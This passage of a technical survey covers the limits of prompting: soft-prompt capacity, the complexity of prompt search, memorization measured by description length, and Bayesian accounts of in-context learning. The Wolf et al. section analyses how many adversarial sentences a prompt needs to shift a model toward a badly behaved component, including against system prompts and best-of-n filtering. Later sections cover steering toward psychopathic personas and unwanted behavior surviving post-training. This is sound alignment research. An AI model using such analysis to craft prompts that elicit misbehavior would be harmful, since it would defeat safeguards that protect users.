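The number of pairs that a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. Suppose *r* is 30, ε is 1, *L* is one million and each output is a single vector. The threshold for a prompt of ten vectors is then 79.5, so with 80 or more pairs, the prompt can produce almost none of the possible output combinations. Because *L* appears inside a logarithm, increasing *L* to 10¹⁶⁰ would raise the threshold only to about 1,620 pairs.

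The proof assumes that vectors have bounded length, as real token vectors do, and that the error is below a third of *r*. It leaves out layer normalization. Getting a useful number for a real model would also require a good estimate of *L*. Meyer and colleagues cite one upper bound for a single attention head that contains an exponential of *r*², so it can be very large.

The theorem also counts all combinations of output vectors, most of which are useless, so a particular useful task may still be reachable. In the group's later experiments, however, the longest text that a soft prompt could reproduce grew in proportion to the number of vectors in the prompt, which agrees with the linear form.

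A second theorem caps the number of pairs for prompts of any length, which shows that the capacity is finite. With *L* at one million, vectors of 768 numbers and the other values as before, the cap is above 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ pairs. A cap that high can't explain a decline in performance at the lengths people use, though Meyer and colleagues present the theorem as the first formal proof that performance declines in long contexts.

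Results for specific kinds of transformer are stricter. In their 2023 paper on universality, Wang and colleagues also gave conditions under which a soft prompt for a transformer with several layers can at best memorize tasks in which different inputs have different outputs. The outputs here are exact vectors, so this limit does not by itself exclude yes-or-no questions, since two different vectors can both lead to the token "yes".

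### Prompts much shorter or longer than the answer

For hard prompts, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) proved limits that depend on how long the prompt is relative to the answer. They state these limits in terms of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Some of their results use the average loss per token.

If prompt length grows more slowly than answer length, then for any given transformer, no prompt can change the average loss by more than a chosen small amount once the answers are long enough. The reason is again competition for attention, this time from the answer itself. For example, if prompt length grows as the square root of answer length, a 10,000-token answer comes with a 100-token prompt. If all attention scores were equal and the query were negligibly short, that prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 tokens of the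 answer and 1% at the end.

A small change in the average can be a large change in total. Lowering the average by 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens lowers the total by 100, which makes the complete answer about 10⁴³ times more probable.

The theorem is also compatible with a short prompt switching a model from one pattern of behavior to another, because it compares the loss on one fixed answer, and the prompt can determine which answer the model begins. If a user asks for a reply in French, the first French words make more French likely, with or without the request. The average loss on the French reply may hardly depend on the prompt, as the theorem requires, even though the model would have replied in English without it.

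A prompt much longer than the answer can prevent the model from answering different queries differently. Consider two queries of equal length that end in the same token, and an answer longer than either. If a long enough prompt makes the model give this answer to one query, the model will give it to the other with nearly the same probability. With *N* such queries that all need different answers, the average loss per query cannot fall much below ln *N*. For four queries this is 1.39, which corresponds to guessing among the four answers with a probability of one quarter each.

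The theorem guarantees only that a long enough prompt overwhelms the query, and the length needed depends on the model. An attention head can score the query's tokens much higher than the prompt's. If the gap is 10, one query token receives as much attention as 22,000 prompt tokens.

Yu and colleagues combine the two problems to show that for certain queries, no transformer of the kind they study can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length. In their example, two queries of equal length have the same very long answer except for its last token. There are too few short prompts to produce every such answer, and a long prompt dilutes attention to the query so much that the model cannot distinguish the two queries. The universal transformer built by Qiu and colleagues avoids this dilution because it puts all its attention on the highest-scoring positions.

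For some transformers, neither limit applies when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. Yu and colleagues prove this by constructing such transformers, and they note that it does not hold for all transformers.

They also ran a small test on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a strict step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt was a summary of the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long as the solution, and the long prompt contained all 90 summaries. The table gives the number of problems solved at the first attempt:

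| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Proportional | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

With the short prompt, the models made their first mistake later in the answer, as the theory suggests, but they solved no additional problems. The success of the proportional prompts is weak evidence about the effect of length, because those prompts revealed the main idea of the solution. The models did worse with the long prompt than with the single summaries, and they sometimes applied the idea from the wrong problem. They still did far better than with no prompt, so at this length the prompt had not stopped them from responding to the queries.

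A prompt that works on the examples someone tried can also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that, in general, ruling this out takes a number of examples proportional to the prompt's length. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, their formula requires about 90,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new data is within ten percentage points of the rate on the examples tried. This guarantee covers every possible prompt at once, and many prompts will work about as well on new data after far fewer examples.

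### How hard it is to find a suitable prompt

Even if a suitable prompt exists, finding it may take too long, because the search problem is NP-complete. Yu and colleagues proved this even for a task with a single question, and also under greedy decoding.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

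The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a search for a prompt. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Yu and colleagues build a transformer with one token for each variable and one for each clause. A prompt sets a variable to true by repeating its token many times and to false by leaving it out. The required answer lists the clause tokens in order, and the transformer makes each one likely only if the prompt satisfies the corresponding clause, so finding a prompt that works means solving the 3-SAT problem.

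This is a worst-case result. The proof builds a new transformer for every list of clauses, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for Llama or for ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues add that their result on optimal prompts doesn't extend to the locally good prompts that practical methods find.

NP-completeness doesn't imply that the search takes exponential time either. That conclusion used to rest on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The refutation doesn't make prompt search easy, because translating a prompt problem into 3-SAT can enlarge it so much that the time saved disappears. No one has found a polynomial-time method or ruled one out.

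### Which limits bind for real models

The fixed ratio within a layer applies to current models at every prompt length, but later layers can get around much of it. Tokens also compete for attention at every length, although a head can offset this by giving some tokens high scores. The linear memory bound holds for prompts of ordinary size too, but without a good estimate of *L* nobody can say how many pairs a particular model can store.

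The theorems about very short and very long prompts and the cap on memory at any length are all asymptotic. They guarantee that a limit sets in eventually, but a real model's context window may end long before that point. NP-completeness is also asymptotic. It describes how the required computation grows as the transformer and the task get larger, whereas a deployed model has a fixed size and a finite number of possible prompts. For large models, the clearest evidence of a practical limit is still experimental, such as the tests in which trained prefixes did much worse than LoRA.

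## How much of an output the prompt itself supplied

The easiest way to make a model produce a text is to put the text in the prompt and ask for a copy. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a post-trained open model, to copy 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model copied both kinds at the same rate. All these passages are reachable, but the prompt supplied their content.

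### Counting bits

We can measure the input's share using description length. The description length of a text is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints it (its Kolmogorov complexity). With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token of a random string takes 15.6 bits to specify, so a string of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits, and for most such strings no program is noticeably shorter. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 fill more tokens, but a one-line program can print them all.

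One can see how much of an output the prompt supplied by comparing the number of bits in the shortest prompt that produces it with the number needed to specify the output without the model. If the two numbers are similar, the prompt may have supplied the whole output. If the prompt is far shorter, the weights must have supplied the rest.

A short prompt can select only a small fraction of the possible longer outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens, and under greedy decoding each produces a single output. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁴²³ of them. This limit holds for every model, trained or not, and the weights determine only which outputs fall within it.

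Yu and colleagues proved a matching result that also covers sampling. Suppose that a prompt works if the model then gives the desired answer at least half the time, and that prompts may be at most half as long as the answer. Their result implies that, for any transformer and any query, at every answer length from two tokens up, there is an answer for which no permitted prompt works. This is because each prompt can work for at most two answers, and there are too few permitted prompts to cover every answer. The two-token threshold is the same for every transformer, whereas their theorem about short prompts and diluted attention takes effect only at a length that depends on the transformer.

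Nearly all excluded outputs are gibberish, so the count does not rule out any particular useful text. It does mean that if ten tokens are enough to force a long text, either the text has a short description of its own or the weights provide one.

### Memorized quotations

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used prompt length to test whether a model has memorized a text. They divided the number of tokens in the text by the number in the shortest prompt they could find that made the model output it, and counted the text as memorized if the ratio was above one. In the open Pythia models, their search found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random strings or for any of the sentences tested from news articles published after training. For Pythia-1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of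 a set of famous quotations.

The ratio can mislead when the output is simple. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that a chat model can answer "count from 1 to 1000" with a very long text, which gives a very high ratio. They set such cases aside because they are interested in copyright. A short description is enough to specify this text without any model, so the ratio exaggerates what the weights supplied.

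Cooper and colleagues found a more serious problem. In their tests, Llama 2 13B produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a prompt shorter than the line itself. It also produced a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, from a prompt shorter than the statement. The Brunson prompt reused some of the statement's words. They suggest a penalty for such overlap, which could disqualify the Brunson prompt without affecting the Gretzky one, but they have not validated it.

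The Brunson result is less surprising when measured in bits instead of tokens. A freely chosen token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries up to 15 bits, while a token of ordinary English carries only a few bits given a good model, because much of the text is predictable. A prompt can therefore have fewer tokens than an English sentence and still contain all the information specific to that sentence.

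Cooper and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on comparable texts that the model can't have seen, and counting only success above that baseline. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia passages, it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages in its training data and about 1.8% of passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore text the model could have predicted without training on it.

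The same comparison can reveal memorized text that almost never appears in the output. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the baseline was as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁵ could therefore count as memorized, although no one could draw enough samples to see it.

### Whole texts in one vector

Token counts are an even worse guide for soft prompts. Besides the single vector that made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens, Kuratov and colleagues learned sets of 16 vectors that made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168. These inputs look tiny next to the texts, but the comparison changes when both are in bits:

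| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 1 | 16 |
| Numbers per vector | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Bits in the vectors, at 16 per number | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| Tokens reproduced | 1,568 | 7,168 |
| Bits needed to list those tokens (vocabulary of 128,256) | about 26,600 | about 121,600 |

In both cases, the vectors take more bits to store than a plain list of the tokens. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that even as a text file, the passage would take up about 0.8 times as much space as the vector.

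The model does not use all those bits. Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to encode a text using the model's predictions, first without the vector and then with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector saved an average of 4,866 bits for book passages, 4,769 for recent fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. These savings were nearly equal, even though the model could reproduce about twice as many tokens of book text as of random words. The model could reproduce a text if encoding it without the vector took fewer bits than a limit, which was roughly the same for all three sources. The model's knowledge of English supplied the predictable part of each text, and the vector supplied the rest, which for random words was nearly everything.

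Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment without giving the model the correct preceding text at each step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, vectors that scored 99.96% on the earlier test reproduced only 40% of the text on average. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, which caused the text after them to go wrong too. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, adding the next token only once the model reproduced the text exactly. With this method, the model still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the reported capacity is real.

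They also tested whether such a vector represents a passage in a form the model can use for other tasks. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, they learned a vector that reproduced the opening text, put it before that text, and had the model choose a continuation. If the vector carried the same meaning as the text, adding it should have done little harm. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, which covers school science. Guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test where the model had to write out its answer, accuracy dropped to almost zero, while a random vector in the same place did little damage.

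Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering". When they blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Attention to the vector was highest in the late layers, yet blocking it in any one of them changed little. So the early processing that lets the model reproduce the text also disrupts its other abilities.

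A vector's capacity also depends on the frozen model. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the test. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Their results include exceptions to their conclusion that capacity always rises with depth and model size. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24, and with four layers it did better than the much larger Qwen3-8B. The measured capacities are lower bounds, because they also depend on the search method. When the researchers learned the vector within a space of 256 dimensions, the full SmolLM2 model's average rose from 335 to 957 tokens.

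Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, gave the model only two learned vectors, repeating the second to fill the remaining positions. The model therefore had no earlier text to build on, neither its own nor the correct text. In a single pass, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens at 99% accuracy, about half as many as it can produce token by token.

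### The shortest program for a task

Description length also applies to skills. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task *T* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ. They write this as C(T_δ), and as C(T_δ | θ) when the program has access to a model's weights θ. The difference is the information that the weights contain about the task:

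I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training only brings them out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it as the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Their experiments concern ordinary tasks, not alignment in the sense of safe conduct.

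In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any data it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or small trained weight matrices. The program stores prompts and examples compressed with the model's own predictions, so wording to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Standard software libraries don't count toward the program's size.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For Olmo3-7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The code needed to run the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the two improvements required only about 1,400 and 1,000 more bits.

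Most of the shortest programs were prompts. Training on a few examples worked better at medium lengths, and trained matrices worked better at the greatest lengths. To reach 78.4% on the math problems, Olmo3-32B needed a program of about 151 kilobytes, more than 250 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared base models with post-trained ones. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score, 67.6%, and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score on following instructions. With random weights, the same network never scored above 1.1% in math. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores.

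Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the program got shorter because post-training made existing abilities easier to access. But the program would also get shorter if post-training had taught the model something new, because the weights would then contain information that the program previously had to supply. Post-training had included training data for both tests, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect.

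All these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist and no algorithm can compute the true minimum for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they could not calculate how much information the weights contain. It is hard to believe that 545 bytes of code could solve math word problems without a model, but they did not measure how long a program would have to be to do so.

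*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, to distinguish training that elicits a latent ability from training that teaches a new one. Its measure adds up the bits needed to encode each training label just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new labels. If 100 labels take 120 bits during training and the finished model needs 0.2 bits per label, the model has absorbed 120 − 20 = 100 bits. If the labels are coin flips, both totals are about 100 bits and the difference is close to zero, because there is no general rule to learn. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, but does not cover prompts.

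### A short input with a rich result

Description length gives a practical test for prompts. If a short prompt produces rich behavior that it does not specify, most of that behavior came from the weights. A ten-token prompt for Llama-3.1-8B carries at most 170 bits. Suppose such a prompt makes the model play a consistent character through hundreds of replies on unrelated subjects, with opinions and habits that the prompt never mentions. 170 bits are too few to specify all of that. The limit applies even if someone searched a long time for the prompt, because a search can only pick one of the possible prompts. The test alone does not establish a latent mode, because the model might still have put the character together from separate pieces of knowledge.

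A long prompt is harder to interpret because it may have supplied the behavior itself, or a much shorter prompt that nobody has found may produce the same behavior. Soft prompts have the same problem, even when they consist of a single vector. The cramming experiments show that one vector can hold more than a thousand tokens of instructions, so a soft prompt that brings out harmful behavior is weak evidence that the weights already contained that behavior.

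The tester also has to decide which part of the behavior to count. Any request for an essay produces a lot of text that the request did not specify, which shows only that the model can write essays. If a prompt asks for insults, the wording comes largely from the weights, but the hostility comes from the prompt. Other forms of cruelty that the prompt neither requested nor implied would be better evidence that the weights link insults to cruelty more generally. As a control, like the one Cooper and colleagues use for texts, the tester could run the same search for an equally complex, invented pattern of conduct that can't have appeared in the model's training data. If prompts of the same length produced that pattern just as easily, the original result would be weak evidence of what this model had learned.

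## Prompting as selection among patterns learned in pretraining

A short prompt can bring out far more behavior than it could spell out. One explanation is that the prompt acts as evidence about where the text comes from. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as encyclopedias, court records and forum posts. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the opening lines which kind of source it is continuing. On this view, a prompt changes the output by changing how probable each source is. Researchers call this the Bayesian account, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. If it is right, prompts select among patterns learned in pretraining rather than create new ones.

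### Inferring the source of a text

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish", although nobody trained it on such lists. Xie and colleagues suggest that the examples point to biographical articles, where a nationality often follows a name.

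In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept that governs how its text unfolds. An ideal predictor averages over the concepts:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

p(c | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | c) · p(c)

The sum runs over all concepts *c*, and the prior p(c) is the concept's share of the training documents. Each example in the prompt multiplies a concept's weight by the probability of that example under the concept. As examples are added, concepts that fit them worse lose weight exponentially, until one concept has almost all the weight. Xie and colleagues prove that this selects the right concept even though a list of unrelated examples looks unlike any real document. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure.

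They also trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. The second failure is what we would expect if prompting selects among patterns learned in pretraining. But a network that has seen only five concepts has little to combine, and a large model may be able to combine what it has learned, as Petrov and colleagues' prefix did with sorting and adding.

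### One coin or a mixture of two

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked which targets a prompt can select, using coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal answer. They trained networks on sequences of flips, each from a coin with its own chance of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the best possible prediction for another head is

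(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt can make this predictor act as if it were predicting one particular coin. Suppose that coin lands heads 20% of the time. After a prefix of three tails, the predicted probability of heads is exactly 1/5, but a single head then moves it to 1/3. After a prefix of 20 heads and 80 tails, the prediction is 0.206, and another head moves it only to 0.214. A long enough prefix with 20% heads leaves almost no uncertainty about the coin's bias.

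Now suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and keeps flipping it. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as probable as the other, so the ideal prediction for the chance of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the chosen coin is almost certainly the 0.8 coin, and the prediction stays at 0.80.

| Predictor | After one head | After ten heads |
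|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Trained on random coins, no prefix | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Trained on random coins, prefix of two heads and two tails | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Without a prefix, the trained predictor's probability of heads is nearly right after one head but far too high after ten. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails corrects the estimate after ten heads but makes the estimate after one head less accurate, because it slows every later update. The two-coin case requires fast updating at first and then none. In Bayesian terms, the target distribution over the coin's bias has two peaks, but the predictor's distribution has only one after any prefix of real flips.

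The experiments were consistent with this. A soft prompt of six vectors made both a small transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network) predict the single coin optimally. None of the 64 possible hard prefixes of that length did so. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved the predictions but never reached the optimum, and lengthening them to 25 vectors helped only slightly. Training all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA in the transformer.

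The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, since vectors that match no token aren't evidence of any source. In a further experiment, a soft prompt brought a transformer with random weights close to optimal predictions for the two coins, even though the network had no learned patterns to select. Its performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used to tune the prompt.

The two-coin limit also depends on the predictor's training data. If all the training coins had biases below 1/3 or above 2/3, a balanced prefix would leave two peaks in the predictor's posterior over the coin's bias. The paper shows that an idealized predictor covering every computable pattern can approximate any computable target after a suitable prompt, which may have to be very long. Large language models fall somewhere between the coin predictor and this idealized one. Their training data include texts about coins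 and probabilities, so a user might describe the two coins in words.

### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Language models predict a biased coin better when the prompt shows its flips than when it describes the bias. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told several open models how often a coin landed heads and measured the probabilities they gave for the next flip. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever the prompt stated. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. When the prompt showed flips instead, three were enough to clearly improve Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate. The updates roughly followed Bayes' rule if older flips counted for less than recent ones, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining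 error to the models' initial bias toward heads.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found larger deviations. They showed seven post-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin flips one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models often updated too little. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, predicting values close to 0 or 1 for coins that were only moderately biased.

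A stricter test applies when the order of the data carries no information. A Bayesian predictor's current prediction must then equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by its own probabilities. The ideal coin predictor passes this test. After one head, it gives another head a probability of 2/3. A second head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, and the weighted average, 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, is 2/3. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports violations of this property in language models and concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

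These results rule out the exact theory for real models but not the looser idea of selection, which requires only that weight shift toward patterns that fit the prompt. Predictions about how much text a shift requires are less well supported, because they depend on the size of each update.

### A mixture with a badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made such a prediction for harmful behavior. They write a model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

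P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt *s* changes the odds of the bad component to

odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose the prompt consists of *n* sentences typical of P₋. Each is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, so each raises the odds. Wolf and colleagues call the components distinguishable at rate β if a new sentence adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s). If we treat the increase as exactly β, the formula becomes

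odds = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

With β at 0.7, each sentence roughly doubles the odds of the bad component. If α is one in a million, the two components are equally likely after about 20 sentences, and the bad one has more than 99% of the weight after 27. Reducing α to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences needed for even odds to about 40.

The theorem measures behavior on a scale from −1 to 1 and assumes that the expected score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

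(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

For the same α and β, and an ε of 0.1, this is about 25 sentences. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several defenses. A system prompt full of good conduct counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker's text must grow in proportion to it. The model's polite replies have the same effect during a conversation. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length rises by ln(100)/β, or about seven sentences.

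Selecting a component with a weight of one in a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, slightly more than a single token can carry. A prompt with twenty sentences of bad conduct contains far more than that, so it may also supply some of the behavior it seems to select.

### Whether the mixture is real

We can write any distribution as a mixture in countless ways, so the equation by itself assumes nothing about the model. For example, we could define P₋ as the model's distribution over texts that open with an insult. Prompting with a single insult would then put all the weight on P₋, but the model would still continue as it normally does after an insult, which could be with an apology.

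The theorem excludes this case by requiring P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt. The result depends mostly on this condition. A component that meets it and has positive weight is already close to what people mean by a misaligned mode. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if a model contained such a component, but not whether real models do. It also doesn't cover components that behave well in most situations and badly in a few.

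Outputs alone can't show that separate components exist inside a model. The coin predictor's probabilities, for example, can also come from an urn that starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. After *k* heads in *n* draws, the chance that the next draw is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same as for the mixture of random coins. The urn contains no coins with hidden biases, only a running count, yet no sequence of draws could distinguish it from the mixture. The theorem still holds because it concerns only outputs, but outputs alone can't show that a second character is stored in the weights.

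Wolf and colleagues found that the representations of well-behaved and badly behaved statements form separate clusters in LLaMA models. This is weak evidence that the models have a component that consistently writes badly behaved text, because a model without one would also need to represent that difference to predict text well.

### Whether a prompt can tell the components apart

The short prompts in the theorem depend on every sentence adding at least a fixed amount of evidence, however long the text already is. If the nth sentence added only 0.7/n, reaching even odds from one in a million would take about 200 million sentences. If the evidence started at 0.7 and halved with each sentence, the odds would never exceed about four in a million. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling can differ when β decays.

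They estimated β for Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract the true components from a model, they used the chat model itself as P₊ and a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as P₋. The estimate was about 20 per sentence, and a separate fit put the crossover at about three sentences. A β of 20 means one sentence changes the odds by a factor of almost 500 million. Much of this probably reflects the style of the fine-tuning data rather than behavior, because the estimate includes every difference between the two models.

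For the base model, the estimated β was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training lowers α but raises β, making bad behavior rarer but easier to single out. In their formula, a fivefold increase in β would cancel the benefit of reducing α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. They leave the conjecture open, and it rests on the same stand-ins.

### Whether the bad component survives training

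Because of the softmax, a model gives every text some probability, but this does not imply that α is positive. A fair coin gives every run of heads some probability, yet after 100 heads in a row the chance of another is still one half, so the fair coin is not a mixture that includes an always-heads coin, however small its weight. For α to be positive, bad text in the prompt has to make further bad text more probable, and training could in principle remove that tendency while leaving every sentence possible.

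The evidence suggests that ordinary post-training does not remove unwanted behavior learned in pretraining. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a Bayesian curve to the behavior of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Post-training had lowered the prior on unwanted behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. In toy models, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also changed what the model had learned about each task. More training, or a different kind, might therefore do more than lower the prior.

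### Fitting the curve to examples and steering

The most detailed test of the belief-updating idea is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that examples in the prompt add evidence for a pattern of behavior, while activation steering changes its prior. Both effects should then add up in the logarithm of the odds:

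log odds = b + a·m + g·N^(1 − s)

Here *b* is the starting value, *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples, and *s* sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. The constants *a* and *g* scale the two effects. If *s* is zero, every example counts equally, as in the simplified formula for Wolf and colleagues' mixture.

The main experiment used the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that finds life meaningless. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The prompt contained up to 128 such questions, answered as the persona would. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so always giving the same answer would have matched the persona only half the time.

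As examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid rise, then a plateau. Steering toward the persona made the rise occur after fewer examples, and steering away from it delayed the rise. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's constants, then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probability of the persona's answers and 0.97 for the number of examples needed to make those answers more likely than not. The formula also worked well for models from two other families and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

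This is good evidence that examples and steering can predictably substitute for each other, even though steered activations don't match those produced by any real prompt. It also means that near the threshold, a few more examples can change the behavior abruptly.

However, the fit suggests that β is not constant, because the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Slower growth can make the required prompt much longer. If evidence grew with the square root of *n* in the earlier calculation, reaching even odds would take about 390 sentences instead of 20.

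A close fit to an S-shaped curve is only modest support for the Bayesian explanation. Arora and colleagues found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted real models about as well as their Bayesian one, and they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many questions, so it doesn't predict individual answers, and they considered only a pattern and its opposite. Very strong steering pushed the answers toward 50–50, contrary to the formula, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

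The curve also fitted a task the model probably had not seen in pretraining. Bigelow and colleagues permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news, so the model had to learn a new mapping from examples. The model needed many more examples than for the personas, but the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was still 0.96. Perhaps pretraining had taught the model a general pattern of relabeling, which the examples then selected. If it instead learned the mapping from the prompt, a curve of this shape would not be evidence that the behavior was already in the weights.

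## Capabilities and assistant behavior obtained by prompting alone

Training improves a model on particular tasks, and a good prompt can sometimes produce much of the same improvement with the weights frozen. To measure how much, researchers compare the frozen model's score with and without the prompt to the score of a trained version. The share of the gain that the prompt recovers is

(prompted − frozen) / (trained − frozen)

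If a frozen model scores 40 without the prompt and 55 with it, and the trained model scores 60, the prompt recovers 75% of the gain from training. This figure is a lower bound on what prompting can recover, because a better prompt may exist. It also depends on how well the developer trained the comparison model.

### Early results with learned vectors

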